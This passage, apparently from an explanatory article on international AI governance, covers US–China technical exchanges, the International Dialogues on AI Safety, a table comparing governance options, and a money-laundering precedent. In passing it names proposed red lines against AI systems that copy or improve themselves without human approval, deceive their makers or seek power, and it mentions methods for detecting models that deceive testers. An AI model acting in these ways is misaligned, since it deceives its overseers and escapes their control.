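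According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests that the United States and China start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers might qualify, because each country benefits if the other's models are honest. Chan warns that distrust could still delay the exchanges.

Scientists have held talks without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They first met in England in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Others would bar systems from deceiving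 their makers, seeking power, carrying out serious cyberattacks or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

In Venice that September, the scientists asked national AI safety authorities to agree on registering models and reporting incidents. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, and Burnham's central warning was about AI improving itself without human control. Nobody can say how much the scientists influenced either. But some of them advise their governments, and the group had found wording that people from both countries could sign well before the politicians needed it.

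The people who attend these meetings represent only themselves and probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do. They also cannot order a company to stop. But the meetings are cheap and can continue when relations between governments break down, so they are worth having whatever else governments agree on.

### How the alternatives compare

The ratings for the world body assume that it has a treaty and that both the United States and China have joined.

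| Arrangement | Speed | Coverage | Legitimacy | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Weeks for a promise; a year or more for a treaty | About 90% of the largest AI supercomputers' capacity | Low outside the two countries | Strong if it is a treaty; none in law so far |
| Manchester Compact | About a year, if members agree | Nearly all frontier development, if the United States and China join | Moderate; most countries have no seat of their own | None until members pass laws |
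| Similar national laws | One to several years in each country | Good for companies; poor for secret state projects | High at home; low for people abroad | Strong within each country, but easy to repeal |
| Institutes and scientists | Months | The institutes' members, plus Chinese researchers in the dialogues | Based on expertise; nobody elected them | None |
| World body | Several years | Potentially every country | Highest, though unelected governments would also vote | Strong on paper, but weak against the United States and China |

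A world body does best on legitimacy and worst on speed. Its advantage in coverage is small for frontier AI today but will grow as more countries learn to build powerful models. The smaller arrangements work better together. Scientists can suggest a red line, the institutes can design a test for it, and the United States and China can promise to apply the test. National laws can then require companies to comply. The promise is the weak point because the two governments distrust each other.

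### Can a small agreement grow?

The fight against money laundering shows how rules set by a small group can spread almost worldwide. In 1989 the G7's leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force, which began with 16 members. The next year it issued forty recommendations, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are, but these did not have the force of a treaty. In 2000 the group began to publish a list of uncooperative countries, and banks elsewhere became wary of doing business there. Governments changed their laws to get off the list. China joined the group in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards.

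An AI club could grow by similar means. It might begin with a few countries sharing tests and incident reports, and later give members' companies easier access to one another's markets, chips or models. Countries outside the club would then have a reason to adopt the same rules.

But most of the countries that follow the money-laundering group's standards had no part in writing the first version, and poor ones complain of the cost. Wide membership did not produce much enforcement, either. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered money. A club for frontier AI would need to be stricter from the start, even if that meant growing more slowly, because a single dangerous system might cause a disaster.

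Rival groups make it harder for a club to grow. Suppose a country values access to a club's technology at 10 and the freedom to ignore its rules at 4. If the club has no rival, the country should join. But if a rival group offers technology worth 7 without those rules, the club's technology is worth only 3 more, which is less than the freedom the country would give up, so it should stay out. The money-laundering group did not face this problem, because no other financial system could replace the one its members controlled.

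Rival AI groups are already starting to form. Washington has Pax Silica, which excludes China, and Beijing has WAICO, which no G7 country has joined. If Chinese chips and models improve, access to American technology will be less of an incentive. Each group may also keep its rules lenient to attract members. Companies could face two sets of tests, and a country unhappy with one group could turn to the other.

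The groups can prevent this without merging. They could start by adopting a common form for reporting incidents, so that officials in Washington could understand a warning from Shanghai and both could share it with Canberra. They could also keep membership open to any country that met the standard, regardless of its allies. The September agreement suggests that the two governments can share a channel while competing over nearly everything else. They could take a modest next step in Miami by agreeing on what counts as an incident, without waiting for a treaty.
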